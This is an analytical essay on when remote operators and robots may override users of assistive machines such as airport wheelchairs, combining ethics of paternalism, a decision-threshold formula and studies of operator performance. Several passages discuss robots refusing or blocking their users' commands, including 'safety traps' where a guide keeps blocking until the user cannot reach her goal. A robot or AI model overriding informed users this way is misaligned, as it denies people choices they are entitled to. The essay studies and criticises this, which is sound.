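Ghosh, Liedo and Riek (2024), in *The Problem of Ableist Paternalism in Assistive Robotics*, accept that carers of people with dementia may sometimes have to override them for safety. But they use the term *ableist paternalism* for benevolent interference based only on the person's disability. It includes giving unwanted help, treating adults as children and assuming that disabled people do not know what they want. An operator who stopped the woman at the ramp simply because she was in a wheelchair would be engaging in ableist paternalism, since her bad hip does not affect her judgement.

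Remote operators are badly placed to assess capacity. Over a loudspeaker, slurred speech after a stroke can sound like drunkenness, and a passenger who does not answer may be deaf. A very drunk traveller, however, may lack capacity for a few hours without having any disability. An operator who questions every passenger with a diagnosis, but does not question the drunk traveller because he only has a sprained ankle, is checking the wrong people.

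A passenger's age can also bias an operator's judgment. In a scenario on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research institute for practical ethics, sensors alert a family that a relative has been in the bathroom too long, and a smartwatch then warns the relative against a glass of wine. Many people who would find this intolerable for themselves accept similar monitoring for someone of eighty. An operator could guard against this bias by imagining a thirty-year-old with a broken leg in the chair. A fall may injure an older passenger more seriously, but the passenger usually knows this at least as well as the operator does.

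### The dignity of risk

In 1972 Robert Perske, an American writer on intellectual disability, used the phrase *dignity of risk* for what people lose when they are protected too much. He argued that ordinary life involves risks, and that shielding people from all of them denies them the chance to learn and to live as adults among others. The phrase is now common in arguments about disability and old age.

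There is also a practical argument for leaving the risk with the user. Mill thought that people know their own circumstances far better than anyone who would interfere. In the airport, the operator knows about the crowd, but the woman knows why she needs the pharmacy. If she has run out of painkillers before a long flight, sending her back to the gate may harm her in a way the operator can't see on camera. Dworkin distinguishes this argument from another he finds in Mill, that choosing is valuable in itself, whether or not the choice is wise. Better information about the user would weaken only the first argument.

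An override may also limit the user's freedom to explore, which is a less dramatic loss than a missed prescription. Boudouraki (2024), in *Examining the implications of automation on user autonomy in robot-mediated presence*, a position paper that reports no experiment, discusses telepresence robots, which are screens on wheels that people steer from elsewhere. She argues that when such a robot drives itself, its user has less say in where it goes and how fast, and loses opportunities to explore, such as deciding which museum exhibit to approach and how long to stay. This may matter more to disabled users, who may have few other ways to take part. She extends her concern to shared-control wheelchairs and cites an argument for the value of being allowed to bump into one another.

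Disability scholars would also object to treating the woman as the problem. Ghosh and colleagues explain that the *medical model* attributes disability to a person's impairments, while the scholars they draw on attribute much of it to inaccessible surroundings and unequal power. If operators keep stopping wheelchairs at the same ramp, the airport has a problem with that ramp. Here, the ramp is full because the airport let two flights unload onto it. Staff could hold back the trolleys for a minute or open another way down.

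This criticism is persuasive about how to run an airport, but an operator with thirty seconds to act cannot redesign the terminal. The dignity of risk also presupposes that the user knows what she is risking, so it does not apply if she falls into a hole that someone else could see but did not mention.

### Duty of care and the provider's own machine

Mill permits an official to seize a man about to cross an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him. An operator also has a duty to act, because someone who has agreed to watch over a journey does wrong by ignoring a danger they have seen. This duty of care clearly requires operators to pay attention, warn users in time and send help. It is much less clear that the duty requires them to use force against an informed adult. Doctors also have a duty of care, and it does not allow them to operate on a competent patient who refuses.

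The provider can argue instead that the chair belongs to it. Feinberg distinguishes people who endanger themselves from people who consent to someone else endangering them. The harbour-wall trip is partly the second kind, because the provider's machine does the driving. Under the legal maxim *volenti non fit injuria*, a person is not wronged by something she consents to, so the provider would not wrong the user by taking her along the wall at her request. But her consent does not oblige the provider to take her. It can refuse without claiming to know what is good for her, just as a taxi driver can refuse to drive a passenger through a flooded street.

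Refusing to carry someone further is different from holding her in place, but stopping a wheelchair can do both. The woman with the bad hip cannot get up and walk on. If the provider will not take her down the ramp, it should offer her another way down, such as an attendant with an ordinary wheelchair. A blind user faces the same difficulty if the provider stops a guide robot in an unfamiliar building.

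It also matters when a passenger learns of the condition. If the company tells her before she sits down that its chairs avoid the ramp when it is full, it has limited the service, but if she first hears this at the top of the ramp, the effect on her is much the same as an override. A rule that exists only to protect passengers from their own informed choices is still paternalistic, even if ownership entitles the company to make it.

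### Can users agree in advance?

If the woman had consented when she sat down to later interventions, stopping her might not be paternalistic. Dworkin takes his model of advance consent from the *Odyssey*, where Odysseus has his men tie him to the mast and tells them to refuse any later order to free him, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. In Dworkin's view, the crew may ignore his change of mind because he wanted protection from it.

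A passenger could make a similar arrangement by telling staff what the danger is, how to recognize it and what they want done. For example, a man with diabetes who becomes confused when his blood sugar falls might say, "If I ask to leave the gate and can't tell you my flight number, stop the chair and fetch my wife."

A box that passengers tick to let staff redirect the chair "for your safety" is a much weaker justification for an override. It specifies no danger, and many passengers will not have read it. If refusing means missing the flight, their agreement is not very free. Dworkin describes the general consent that people might give to protective laws as more or less a blank cheque, which therefore needs carefully defined limits. The permission passengers give by ticking the box needs such limits too.

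Philosophers differ over how far people can bind themselves. Mill rejects contracts to sell oneself into slavery, because they use freedom to abolish it, and he doubts that any agreement should be irrevocable unless it is about money. Arneson notes that Feinberg's ideal of personal sovereignty gives competent people more room to restrict their own future choices. For a fifteen-minute ride, the difference matters mainly when circumstances change. Suppose the man with diabetes asks to leave because the airline has moved his flight, and he gives the correct flight number. The condition he set has not been met, so the operator should follow his new instruction. If the woman is thinking clearly when she says no at the ramp, the box she ticked an hour earlier gives the operator very little authority to ignore her.

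### Robot-mediated paternalism

Ghosh and colleagues define *robot-mediated paternalism* as a robot's involvement in an action meant to benefit the user when she is unaware of the aim or does not want it. They call it "mediated" because robots have no benevolent intentions, and responsibility lies with the people who designed the behaviour. In their example, María lives alone after a stroke and refuses a nurse. Her son offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health. If he imposed it on her, its presence alone would be paternalistic, and so would every alert it sent without her agreement. Ghosh and colleagues do not settle what should happen if María and her son cannot agree.

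Their definition also covers interventions that the user never notices. If an operator caps the chair's speed to spare the woman's hip and doesn't tell her, she may think the chair is just slow. The definition can apply to design decisions too. A company that leaves shops off the chair's menu is being paternalistic if it does so because it thinks disabled passengers are better off going straight to the gate, but not if it does so because mapping the shops is expensive, although the passenger's choice is just as limited. Ghosh and colleagues say that a robotic wheelchair has a high capacity to override its user's wishes because she depends on it to move. Their paper presents a framework and plans for a designers' checklist, but no measurements.

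Such work does not always account for the operator. In *The case for an intervention scale to design the balance of authority*, Van Maris, Sumpter and colleagues (2021) treat a care robot and its user as a single system and ask which of the two has overall control. In a supervised wheelchair, the operator may have overall control instead.

There is some evidence that the involvement of other people matters to users. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (Yang, Patel and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 21 people aged 18 to 34, recruited at an American university, about a household robot. Participants watched a ninety-second video of the robot and read about four versions of it. For each version, they answered six questions on a five-point scale about their expected *sense of agency*, meaning how far they would feel in control of their actions and the results.

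The researchers' statistical model estimated users' sense of agency at 3.4 when they drove the robot remotely, 2.5 when it acted by itself after they had taught it, and 1.5 when it acted by itself on the manufacturer's program. The estimate was about 1.4 when a professional drove the robot remotely, or 2.6 if the user trusted that person. Involving a third party, whether manufacturer or operator, therefore lowered the sense of agency by about two points, while the robot's acting by itself lowered it by less than one. When both were present, the total drop was smaller than the sum of the two.

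Participants also ranked the four versions for household tasks. They tended to prefer robots that acted by themselves for watering plants and fetching the post, but they overwhelmingly ranked the version they drove themselves first for preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medicine after surgery. They wanted more control when the risk was greater, which counts against the assumption that users will welcome an operator as soon as there is danger.

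However, nobody in the study used a robot, and none of the tasks involved travel. The imagined professional drove the robot throughout, but an airport operator may step in for only a few seconds. Yang and colleagues call for research with physically disabled people. Their results suggest that losing control to a stranger is a real drawback, but don't show when preventing an injury justifies it. There is little other research to draw on. In *Variable Autonomy through Responsible Robotics*, Reinmund, Salvini and colleagues (2024) reviewed 42 papers on robots whose autonomy changes during use, and reported an absence of qualitative evidence about how people experience them.

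### Where the positions agree and differ

The hard paternalist in the table, like Arneson, weighs the harm against how much the override interferes with the user's control of her own life.

| Case | Soft paternalist | Hard paternalist |
|---|---|---|
| The chair is about to hit a child | Stop it | Stop it |
| There is a hole in the ramp and no time to warn the user | Stop, then tell her | Stop, then tell her |
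| The ramp is crowded and the user does not know | Tell her, with a brief stop if necessary | Tell her, with a brief stop if necessary |
| The ramp is crowded, and the user knows and wants to go on | Let her go | Let her go, since the likely harm is small |
| A very drunk passenger steers towards a staircase | Stop and send help | Stop and send help |
| An informed user wants to ride along the harbour wall in a storm | Let her go | Send her along the inland path |

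The two positions differ only in the harbour wall case, where the harm would be severe and irreversible, the user has knowingly accepted the risk, and she would give up little by avoiding it. Even there, a hard paternalist who followed Dworkin might let the storm photographer proceed. A strong supporter of the dignity of risk would let her proceed, and would probably also object to a stop on the crowded ramp if a warning would have been enough.

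Few airport journeys will be as dangerous as a ride along a harbour wall, so operators with quite different principles could agree about most trips. They would need to agree on the facts, such as whether the woman heard the warning or whether a silent passenger is confused or deaf. They would also need to agree on how probable an injury must be before they act, and none of these philosophers gives a figure.

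## How can the decision be written as a rule?

An operator needs to know roughly how likely an injury must be to justify an override. Under the simplest rule, the operator weighs the harm an override would probably prevent against the harm it would do, including the loss of the user's choice.

### Deriving a threshold

Suppose the operator is watching the woman's chair approach the ramp. Let p be the chance that she will be hurt if the operator does nothing, and let H be the size of that harm. The expected harm of doing nothing is then p × H.

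An override prevents only a share q of the harm, because the stop may come late or someone may walk into the stationary chair. It also brings other risks, such as a jolt to her hip, with expected harm r. A is the loss she bears from having her choice displaced, even if the operator was right about the danger. The total expected loss from overriding is therefore p(1 − q)H + r + A.

The operator should override only if this is less than pH, which simplifies to:

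pqH > r + A

Dividing both sides by qH gives the threshold, p*, that the chance of harm has to exceed:

p* = (r + A) / (qH)

The threshold is low when the possible injury is serious and an override would reliably prevent it, and high when the override is risky or the choice matters a lot to the user. If qH is smaller than r + A, as it might be for a bruised shin, the threshold is above 100% and an override would not be justified even if the injury were certain.

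Doctors have a similar rule for deciding whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor withholds treatment below the lower threshold, treats at once above the higher one, and tests first in between. An operator can likewise ask the user a question or look through another camera before deciding.

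*The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives a later version of the treatment threshold. It multiplies the harm of treatment by the weight the patient gives that harm, then divides the result by the harm of the illness times the share of that harm that treatment prevents. The formula is almost the same, with only r in the numerator. It doesn't need A because a patient whose risk is above the threshold can still refuse treatment, whereas a user cannot refuse an operator's override.

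Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same outcome twice, which an operator could easily do. If a "dangerous" ramp is one that will certainly hurt the user, H is the full injury. If it is one that hurts a tenth of users, the operator must divide either p or H by ten, but not both.

*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives a comparable threshold for a person taking over from an automatic controller. Under this rule, a takeover is worthwhile if the expected saving exceeds the cost of switching divided by the chance that the human actually intervenes. In a simulation of a drone descending to a set height, with a simulated human, the rule had a total cost of 40.5, compared with 43.2 when the human flew throughout and 45.6 when the controller did. Giving the human control whenever the drone's error passed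 a fixed limit did worst, at 55.3, so in this test the size of the error alone was a poor guide to whether somebody should take over. The formula has nothing corresponding to A, because the drone carries nobody and the human shares the controller's goal.

### The ramp in numbers

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose one detour in 200 is dangerous, meaning that the user will be hurt unless somebody steps in. Software alerts the operator to 90% of the dangerous detours and 5% of the safe ones.

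Out of 20,000 detours, 100 are dangerous, and the software flags 90 of them. It also flags 995 of the 19,900 safe ones. So 90 of the 1,085 alerts are correct, and a flagged detour has about an 8.3% chance of being dangerous.

Suppose the injury has a size of 100, and an override would prevent 80% of it but cause an expected new harm of 2. The woman has seen the crowd and still wants to use the ramp, so the operator sets A at 6. The threshold is (2 + 6) / (0.8 × 100), or 10%. Since 8.3% is below that, the operator should not override her, but can ask whether she would rather take the lift, or warn her about the alert.

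Now suppose she does not know about the crowd. Stopping her overrides a choice she made without knowing an important fact, so the operator sets A at only 1. The threshold drops to 3.75%, and the alert is well above it.

This only shows that overriding her would be better than doing nothing. If there is time to speak to her, an override also has to be better than a warning. Suppose the interruption from a warning counts as a burden of 0.5, and the warning prevents only 60% of the expected harm because she may not hear it or may decide to go on.

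| Operator's action | Expected harm that remains | Cost of acting | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 8.3 | 0 | 8.3 |
| Warn | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Override | 1.7 | 3 | 4.7 |

The operator should therefore warn her, and may override her if there is no time for a warning. If warnings prevented less than about half of the harm, overriding would be the better choice even with plenty of time to warn her, so the calculation should assume reasonably good loudspeakers.

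### Why most alerts are false

The software in the example catches nine out of ten dangerous detours, but about eleven in twelve of its alerts are false because of the *base-rate effect*. Safe detours outnumber dangerous ones by 199 to 1, so a small error rate among the safe ones produces far more alerts than the dangerous ones do.

If the company cuts wrong flags from 5% to 2%, the software flags 398 safe detours instead of 995, and the chance that an alert is right rises to about 18%. If it keeps wrong flags at 5% but catches every dangerous detour, the chance rises only to about 9%. Catching them all would prevent some injuries, but it would do little to help an operator decide what to do about a particular alert.

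Pilots have had the same problem. Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos (2012) report that in some situations more than 80% of the alerts from TCAS, the collision warning system for aircraft, came during normal procedures with no risk of collision. They describe a successor, ACAS X, that assigns a penalty to each alert and weighs it against the expected penalty for a collision. In simulations it cut alerts by 40% and collision risk by 47%, so a system can issue fewer alerts without being less safe. It still issued 38% more alerts than TCAS when aircraft approached parallel runways, a procedure its designers had not explicitly modelled. A wheelchair company could expect similar trouble wherever people routinely pass close to the chairs.

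Frequent false alerts may also lead people to stop paying attention to them. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which the warnings sometimes missed hazards and sometimes sounded when there was no hazard. Participants ignored them whether their overall reliability was high or low. Earlier studies disagree about how closely compliance follows reliability, and the participants in this experiment were drivers, not remote operators. Still, an operator who had just dismissed eleven alerts might well dismiss the twelfth.

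### Is there enough time?

An override must take effect before an injury to prevent it. Real delays vary, but suppose, again with invented numbers, that the picture takes 0.25 seconds to reach the operator, who needs 5 seconds to understand the scene and 1 second to decide. The command takes another 0.25 seconds to reach the chair, which needs 1 second to stop, for a total of 7.5 seconds. If the harm would occur in less than 7.5 seconds, q is zero and no chance of harm is high enough to justify the attempt.

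At one metre per second, the chair travels about seven metres before it stops, including the 6.5 seconds before braking begins. The on-board safety function therefore has to handle anything that appears closer than that, such as a child running out, a trolley swinging across or the edge of a hole. An operator who was already watching and understood the scene would respond 5 seconds sooner, and the chair would stop in about two metres. In the case where workers had left a hole two metres ahead, even this operator would stop the chair only at the edge. A robotaxi at 30 mph travels nearly 90 metres in the 6.5 seconds before it begins to brake.

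Kochenderfer and colleagues illustrate the same limit with a simplified version of ACAS X. If pilots need exactly 5 seconds to respond, the best policy is not to alert them when a collision is less than 5 seconds away. The policy also delays some earlier alerts when the two aircraft are at almost the same height, because a short wait may show which will end up higher and so prevent a needless alert or an instruction to go the wrong way.

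The operator at the ramp can use time in a similar way. If a short conversation takes 10 seconds, the operator needs 17.5 seconds to warn the woman, hear her answer and still be able to stop the chair, which travels about 17 metres in that time. The ramp is 30 metres away, so the operator has time to talk to her, and even to watch the crowd for a few seconds first. An override without a warning makes sense only for dangers between about 7 and 17 metres ahead. Even then, the operator can often briefly override only her pace and still talk to her, because at half speed the chair travels less than 9 metres during the whole procedure.

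This leaves remote operators mainly with hazards that develop slowly, such as a crowded ramp, a closed corridor or a confused passenger heading for the exit. In most of these cases, the operator has time to talk with the passenger.

### Can a choice be priced against an injury?

One objection to the formula is that A and H are different kinds of thing. Setting them at 6 and 100 implies that displacing the woman's choice seventeen times is about as bad as injuring her once, and no measurement could show whether that is right. A small change in A can also change the decision. After an alert with an 8.3% chance of danger, the operator should override her if A is 4 but not if it is 5, so a company worried about injury claims would have a reason to prefer 4.

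A defender of the formula could reply that operators give choice a weight whether or not they write it down. In this example, an operator who steps in whenever the chance of harm passes 5% acts as if A were 2. Once the number is written down, passengers can object that it is too low. Djulbegovic and colleagues let patients decide how heavily the harms of treatment count, and an airport could ask passengers before the ride how much they would mind a detour.

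A simulation by Igbinedion and Karaman (2023), in *Learning When to Ask for Help*, shows how much depends on such a penalty. They trained a robot to decide when to ask a human for help finding its way through buildings, with a route-planning program standing in for the human. Without help, the robot reached its goal 52% of the time.

| Price on human help | Share of the journey with human help | Success |
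|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71% | 96% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 91% |
| 1.0 | 13% | 62% |

The researchers preferred the middle penalty because it gave the most improvement for the amount of help. If failure had meant an injury, they might well have chosen a penalty of zero. Their penalty was for the helper's effort rather than for overriding a passenger's choice, but a designer's value for A would determine the operators' behaviour in much the same way.

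A better estimate of A would not solve another problem. Suppose the company improves its software so that an alert means an 18% chance of danger. This exceeds the 10% threshold for the woman who knows about the crowd and wants to go on, so under the rule the operator should now override her. The operator learns more from the alert than before, but could pass that information on to her. It is not obvious why better information about her risk should transfer the decision to somebody else.

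### Ordered rules

The operator can avoid trading choices against injuries by asking questions in a fixed order:

1. Is the chair likely to injure a bystander? If so, override.
2. If only the user is at risk, is she unaware of the danger or unable to decide? If so, warn her or get help, and override if there is no time.
3. Otherwise, warn her and let her go.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) proposes a partly similar order for machines that refuse commands. A user can overrule a refusal meant to protect her, but not one meant to protect other people, who have no chance to consent to the risk. She can also insist on something illegal if she accepts liability. In one example, a robotaxi refuses to make an illegal U-turn, and a passenger who needs to reach a hospital forces it to turn. If the turn endangered a cyclist, her accepting liability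 would not make it acceptable under the first rule above.

An example from Slavkovik and colleagues also shows why the user's knowledge matters. A blind person at a green light tells a robot guide dog to go, but a driver is running the red light. In their discussion, they put this among the cases where the human should have no choice, but in their summary table, users can overrule any refusal based on danger to themselves. The second question resolves this conflict. The robot should stay put because the user does not know about the car and there is no time to tell her, but once she knows, she can decide for herself.

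Ordered rules still need numbers, because somebody has to define "likely". An operator who acted on every slight risk to bystanders would never let the chair leave. One solution is to drop A from the formula, so that the operator does not weigh the user's choice against a bystander's injury. With the other numbers unchanged, the operator would step in when the chance of injury was above 2.5%. For a bump with a size of only 5, the threshold would be 50%.

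| Case | Threshold formula | Ordered rules |
|---|---|---|
| User unaware, 8.3% chance of injury to her, no time to warn | Override, since the threshold is 3.75% | Override |
| The same, with time to warn | Warn | Warn |
| User knows, 8.3% chance of injury to her | Ask or warn, since the threshold is 10% | Warn only |
| User knows, 18% chance of injury to her | Override | Warn only |
| User knows, 8.3% chance of injury to a bystander | Ask or warn, since the threshold is 10% | Override, since the threshold is 2.5% |

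The last row shows a flaw in the formula, which is easily corrected by setting A to zero when the harm would fall on somebody else. The disagreement about the 18% case is harder to remove because it comes from the dispute between soft and hard paternalists. The disagreement is even greater in the harbour wall case. If a death has a size of 10,000 and A is 6, the formula's threshold is 0.1%. Even if A is 60 for the woman who has photographed storms for thirty years, the threshold is below 1%. But under the ordered rules, the operator could only warn her, however likely she was to drown.

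The ordered rules seem the better basis for an airport, with the formula used to calculate the numbers for the first two questions. Most injuries there would be moderate, most passengers can answer a question, and the ordered rules don't require anyone to decide how many detours would be as bad as a broken wrist.

### Rules that researchers have tried on robots

Published rules for robots generally give less attention to the user's choice. *The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models a guide dog and its handler as a game in which the handler proposes a movement and the guide obeys or blocks it. The guide gains 1 for blocking a harmful movement and loses 1 for blocking a harmless one. It always knows whether a movement is harmful, which no operator does. If it knew only the probability of harm, it would do best to block whenever harm was more likely than not. In a second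 version, meant for training software, the guide also loses 1 for allowing harm, so it would do best to block whenever the probability of harm was above one third. Both thresholds are far above 10% because a needless refusal counts as much as an injury.

Hornig and Mirsky also identify *safety traps*, situations in which the guide can keep the handler safe indefinitely by blocking harmful movements, but the handler can no longer reach the goal. An operator whom the company judges only on injuries could trap the woman with the bad hip in a similar way, by stopping her at the ramp, then in the crowd by the lift, then in the next corridor. Each stop might pass the threshold by itself. To prevent this, A should rise with every override on the same journey, and rise steeply if the next one would stop her from reaching the pharmacy.

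*When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) simulates robots that can refuse risky commands. The simplest rule is to refuse when the estimated risk passes a fixed threshold, 50% by default. Another rule shifts the threshold with the person's trust and mood. That may help a household robot stay on good terms with its owner, but it would be a strange way to decide on an override, because a passenger's irritation doesn't make a collision more likely. The robot's options short of refusal are more useful to operators. It can propose a safer alternative, or it can ask for clarification, which halves the random error in its risk estimate.

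The most concrete takeover test is for delivery robots. *AURA* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that lets an operator guide a pavement robot by typing a short command, drawing a path on the video or indicating a direction and speed. To decide whether a human is needed, software projects the robot's predicted path, at the robot's full width, onto the camera image. It calls for a takeover if more than 10% of that area overlaps with walls, obstacles or other impassable ground. A second program compares the predicted path with the operator's reference route and flags clear departures, such as a wrong turn. The robot then carries out its plan, receives an instruction or hands over control completely.

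Ma and colleagues applied this test to recorded video and estimated that operators would have to act 44% less often if they gave instructions instead of driving. In a pilot of about 2.8 kilometres on real pavements, a human was in control 1.7% of the time, compared with 10% to 17% for three other systems.

The 10% in this test is a share of the picture, not a chance of harm, and it is the same for a hedge as for a flight of steps. The operator's route is a sensible standard for a robot carrying groceries, because it has no passenger who might want to go elsewhere. If the same standard were applied to the woman's wheelchair, her trip to the pharmacy would count as a wrong turn and trigger a takeover before she came near the crowd. The reference route would have to be the one she had chosen, and the software would have to update it whenever she changed her mind.

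## How well do remote operators judge when to step in?

A rule for overrides helps only if operators can apply it without too many unnecessary or missed interventions. In simulator experiments, people often step in unnecessarily when a vehicle has stood still for a while and they cannot see why. The best-documented failures on real roads, by contrast, include an operator giving a car a wrong answer and cars sending requests for help faster than operators could respond.

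### An alert that made people wait

Bogg and Birrell (2026), in *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, tested whether an on-screen alert improves these decisions. Their 24 participants remotely monitored self-driving cars in a simulation of Coventry, England. Each participant watched fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for fifteen minutes each. For each car, the screen showed video from the forward camera, a text message from the car, a timer for how long it had been stationary, and a coloured border. Participants could not drive the cars themselves. If they thought a car was stuck, they assigned it to an imaginary colleague.

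The border was green while a car moved, normally turned amber once the car had stood still for ten seconds, and was red if the car might have stopped for good. In each trial, the researchers disabled the amber alert for the last stop of one car. Half of these stops were "call dilemmas", long stops designed to prompt an intervention, such as a car staying put after the traffic light turns green. The rest were distractors of similar length that needed no help.

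Without the alert, participants intervened more often in both kinds of stop, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to miss more of the call dilemmas. The alert therefore reduced unnecessary interventions, but also interventions that the researchers had expected and may have wanted.

Bogg and Birrell suggest that an unexplained stop makes people uneasy and that people prefer acting to waiting, but they measured neither. A simpler explanation is that participants had learned from the instructions that amber meant a car had stopped but would probably move again soon, so the "alert" was partly a reassurance. The altered stop was also always the last one for that car, so practice or fatigue may have played a part.

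Most of the unnecessary interventions came while a passenger was getting in or out.

| Reason for the stop | Share of unnecessary interventions | Average length of stop |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger getting in or out | 53.7% | 45.2 seconds |
| Traffic lights | 22.4% | 21.0 seconds |
| Congestion | 17.4% | 21.7 seconds |
| Pedestrians on the road | 6.4% | 12.3 seconds |

Participants were much more likely to intervene the longer a stop lasted, with a correlation of 0.83, so the length of the passenger stops may explain much of their share of the interventions. But participants also complained that they could not tell how a pick-up was going. One said that as time passed without news, the stop began to look like a malfunction. Some asked for video from inside the car or messages about the passenger's movements. Without either, an operator would be most likely to interrupt the people who take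 longest to get in, such as the woman with the bad hip.

The car's message had the strongest effect on whether participants stepped in. They helped 92% of the time when the car requested it and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. These figures mainly show how often people followed the message, rather than how well they judged the situation. An operator who relies on the message this heavily will tend to miss needed interventions when the software wrongly reports that all is well.

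### Experience and patience

Inexperienced operators also seem to step in too soon. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 people to supervise a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Eleven were novices, eleven had some knowledge of robotics and five were experienced. Everyone watched the same four recorded runs and could intervene once in each by marking a point on the map for the robot to drive to. The researchers then continued the simulation to measure how much ground the robot covered.

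Novices stepped in earliest. The other two groups waited until closer to the moment when the robot would have failed, and their robots covered more ground than a robot left alone. The novices' robots covered no more ground than a robot left alone, and some covered less. By that measure, many of the novices' interventions were unnecessary. However, the experienced participants also chose better directions, pointing the robot away from the obstacle, so the study does not show that novices would have succeeded just by waiting longer.

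In one run, the robot met no serious trouble until near the end, when it chose a long tunnel it had already explored over a short new one. Only a few participants corrected this, presumably because the others had already used their single intervention when the robot did not need it. The robot did better alone than with human help. Real operators can intervene more than once, but an operator busy with one user's harmless stop may similarly miss another user's emergency.

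Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their skill. On a ten-point scale, novices rated their confidence at 7.0, experienced participants at 6.8 and those in between at 4.2, although only 19 people answered. Most participants, especially novices, preferred that the robot ask for help rather than leave them to spot the problem.

With only five experienced participants, the study is weak evidence about experts. *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence, from 16 search missions with real robots totalling ten hours. Teams with a human operator found more objects, covered more ground and went longer between safety-related events than robots working alone, though they were slower to respond to information from the robots. In routine conditions, the two did about equally well. Skilled operators therefore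 seem to help most in difficult conditions, and may make little difference in an airport corridor on an ordinary morning.

### How long does it take to understand a scene?

A remote operator has to notice what is in the scene, understand how it affects the journey and predict what will happen next. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) describes these as three levels of *situation awareness*, each depending on the one before. An operator who has not noticed a luggage trolley cannot predict that it will cross the wheelchair's path. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness* argues that remote operators will probably gain situation awareness more slowly than drivers, because they know little about what happened before they joined and depend on second-hand information.

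Estimates of how long operators need to assess a situation vary. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of people supervising drones, allows about 5 seconds to take in a situation, plus 33 seconds to fly the drone by hand, based on three pilot studies. Participants in the Coventry experiment took an average of 13 seconds to respond, according to Coventry University's *How many self-driving vehicles can one person monitor at the same time?* (2025). The university describes this as close to the time people need to evaluate a situation fully.

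The 13 seconds probably include some deliberate waiting, since participants were looking at stationary cars that might soon move off. If an operator needed all 13 seconds to understand a scene and decide, the wheelchair in the earlier timing example would travel about 14 metres before it stopped, instead of seven.

Better displays may help operators judge when to step in. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, gave 18 people a vest that vibrated on the side where a hazard was approaching. Participants monitored a simulated car or drone while up to three other vehicles converged on it. They rated their awareness higher when they used the vest, alone or with screens, than when they used screens alone, and did not report a heavier workload. They rated their awareness lower for the drone, where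 hazards could also come from above and below.

In principle, such a vest could let an airport operator feel a trolley coming up behind a wheelchair. But participants rated their own awareness, and Wang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which scores on the same questionnaire followed people's confidence more closely than their actual knowledge. The confident novices in the tunnel study are another reason to think that an operator who feels better informed may still miss the trolley.

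### How many machines can one person watch?

A simple formula estimates how many machines one operator can handle, a number called *fan-out*. It divides the average time between one machine's needs for attention by the average time an operator takes to deal with each one. If each wheelchair needs an operator for thirty seconds every five minutes, one operator can serve ten. In *FleetScape*, a drone needs attention about every 263 seconds and the average interaction takes about 25 seconds, so the formula gives between ten and eleven drones per operator.

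An operator working at this limit is always busy and has no time to notice a crowd on a ramp unless a robot sends an alert about it. Missed interventions would therefore probably start to rise well before the operator reached the limit.

People who only monitor, and leave the driving to others, still seem to manage fewer machines than that. In their first paper on the Coventry experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell report that situation awareness was best with five cars and monitoring was best with five to seven. They think people can cope with nine for a short time without performing significantly worse. The university, however, describes a considerable drop at nine. With only three cars, some participants tended to micromanage, stepping in when no help was needed. Giving operators slightly more cars to watch might therefore reduce unnecessary interventions.

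Bogg, Birrell and two colleagues note in *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?* (2026) that some companies propose one operator for more than 30 vehicles. An operator responsible for that many can only respond to calls for help, as Waymo's agents do, and so should step in unnecessarily less often but miss more cases where intervention is needed.

### What experiments without a user leave out

None of these experiments had a real user on board, so the researchers judged an intervention by its effect on the machine. In the Coventry study, the right response to a pick-up was always to leave the car alone. But a real car might be stopped because a passenger has trapped her coat in the door. The software would be working properly and the operator would see an ordinary stop, but not stepping in would be a missed intervention.

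Participants could also step in without anyone losing anything, because they were only reassigning a car in a video. Real operators might intervene less if a passenger complained each time, or more if they feared being blamed for an injury. The experiments therefore cannot show how often operators would override real passengers unnecessarily.

Participants also had nobody to talk to, so none of these studies measured whether a short conversation with the user improves an operator's judgement.

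Real shifts are also longer and duller. The Coventry researchers scheduled about one call dilemma per car every ten minutes, or about thirteen in a fifteen-minute trial with nine cars. An operator who sees one real emergency a month may be much slower to recognise it. The comparisons within each experiment, such as alert versus no alert, are more likely to hold in real operation than the measured rates.

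### The range of situations

Simulated stops and tunnels also cover few of the situations that operators may face. For *Human-Centred Classification of Remote Operation Intervention Scenarios for Automated Vehicles*, Medojevic, Bogg and colleagues (2026) interviewed 13 local safety experts at the National Exhibition Centre near Birmingham, where a self-driving shuttle is due to run. The experts worked in traffic safety, bus driving, event management and marshalling. In two group sessions of about an hour, they wrote possible difficulties on notes and placed them on a map of the route. The researchers turned these into 105 scenarios.

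Some situations involve animals or objects, such as a horse standing in the road, a deer leaping over a fence, a barrier blown along by the wind or a carpet roll blocking the way. Others involve people, such as drivers who enter a roundabout on the wrong side. A remote operator might well help a shuttle past the horse or the carpet roll, since neither is likely to move soon. The deer would have left or been hit before an operator understood the scene.

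The scenarios challenged the vehicle to perceive something, manoeuvre or decide where to go. Only 18 involved just one of these challenges, while 59 involved two and 28 involved all three. For example, if a forklift is driving towards the shuttle on the wrong side of the road, the vehicle has to see it, get around it and choose a lane.

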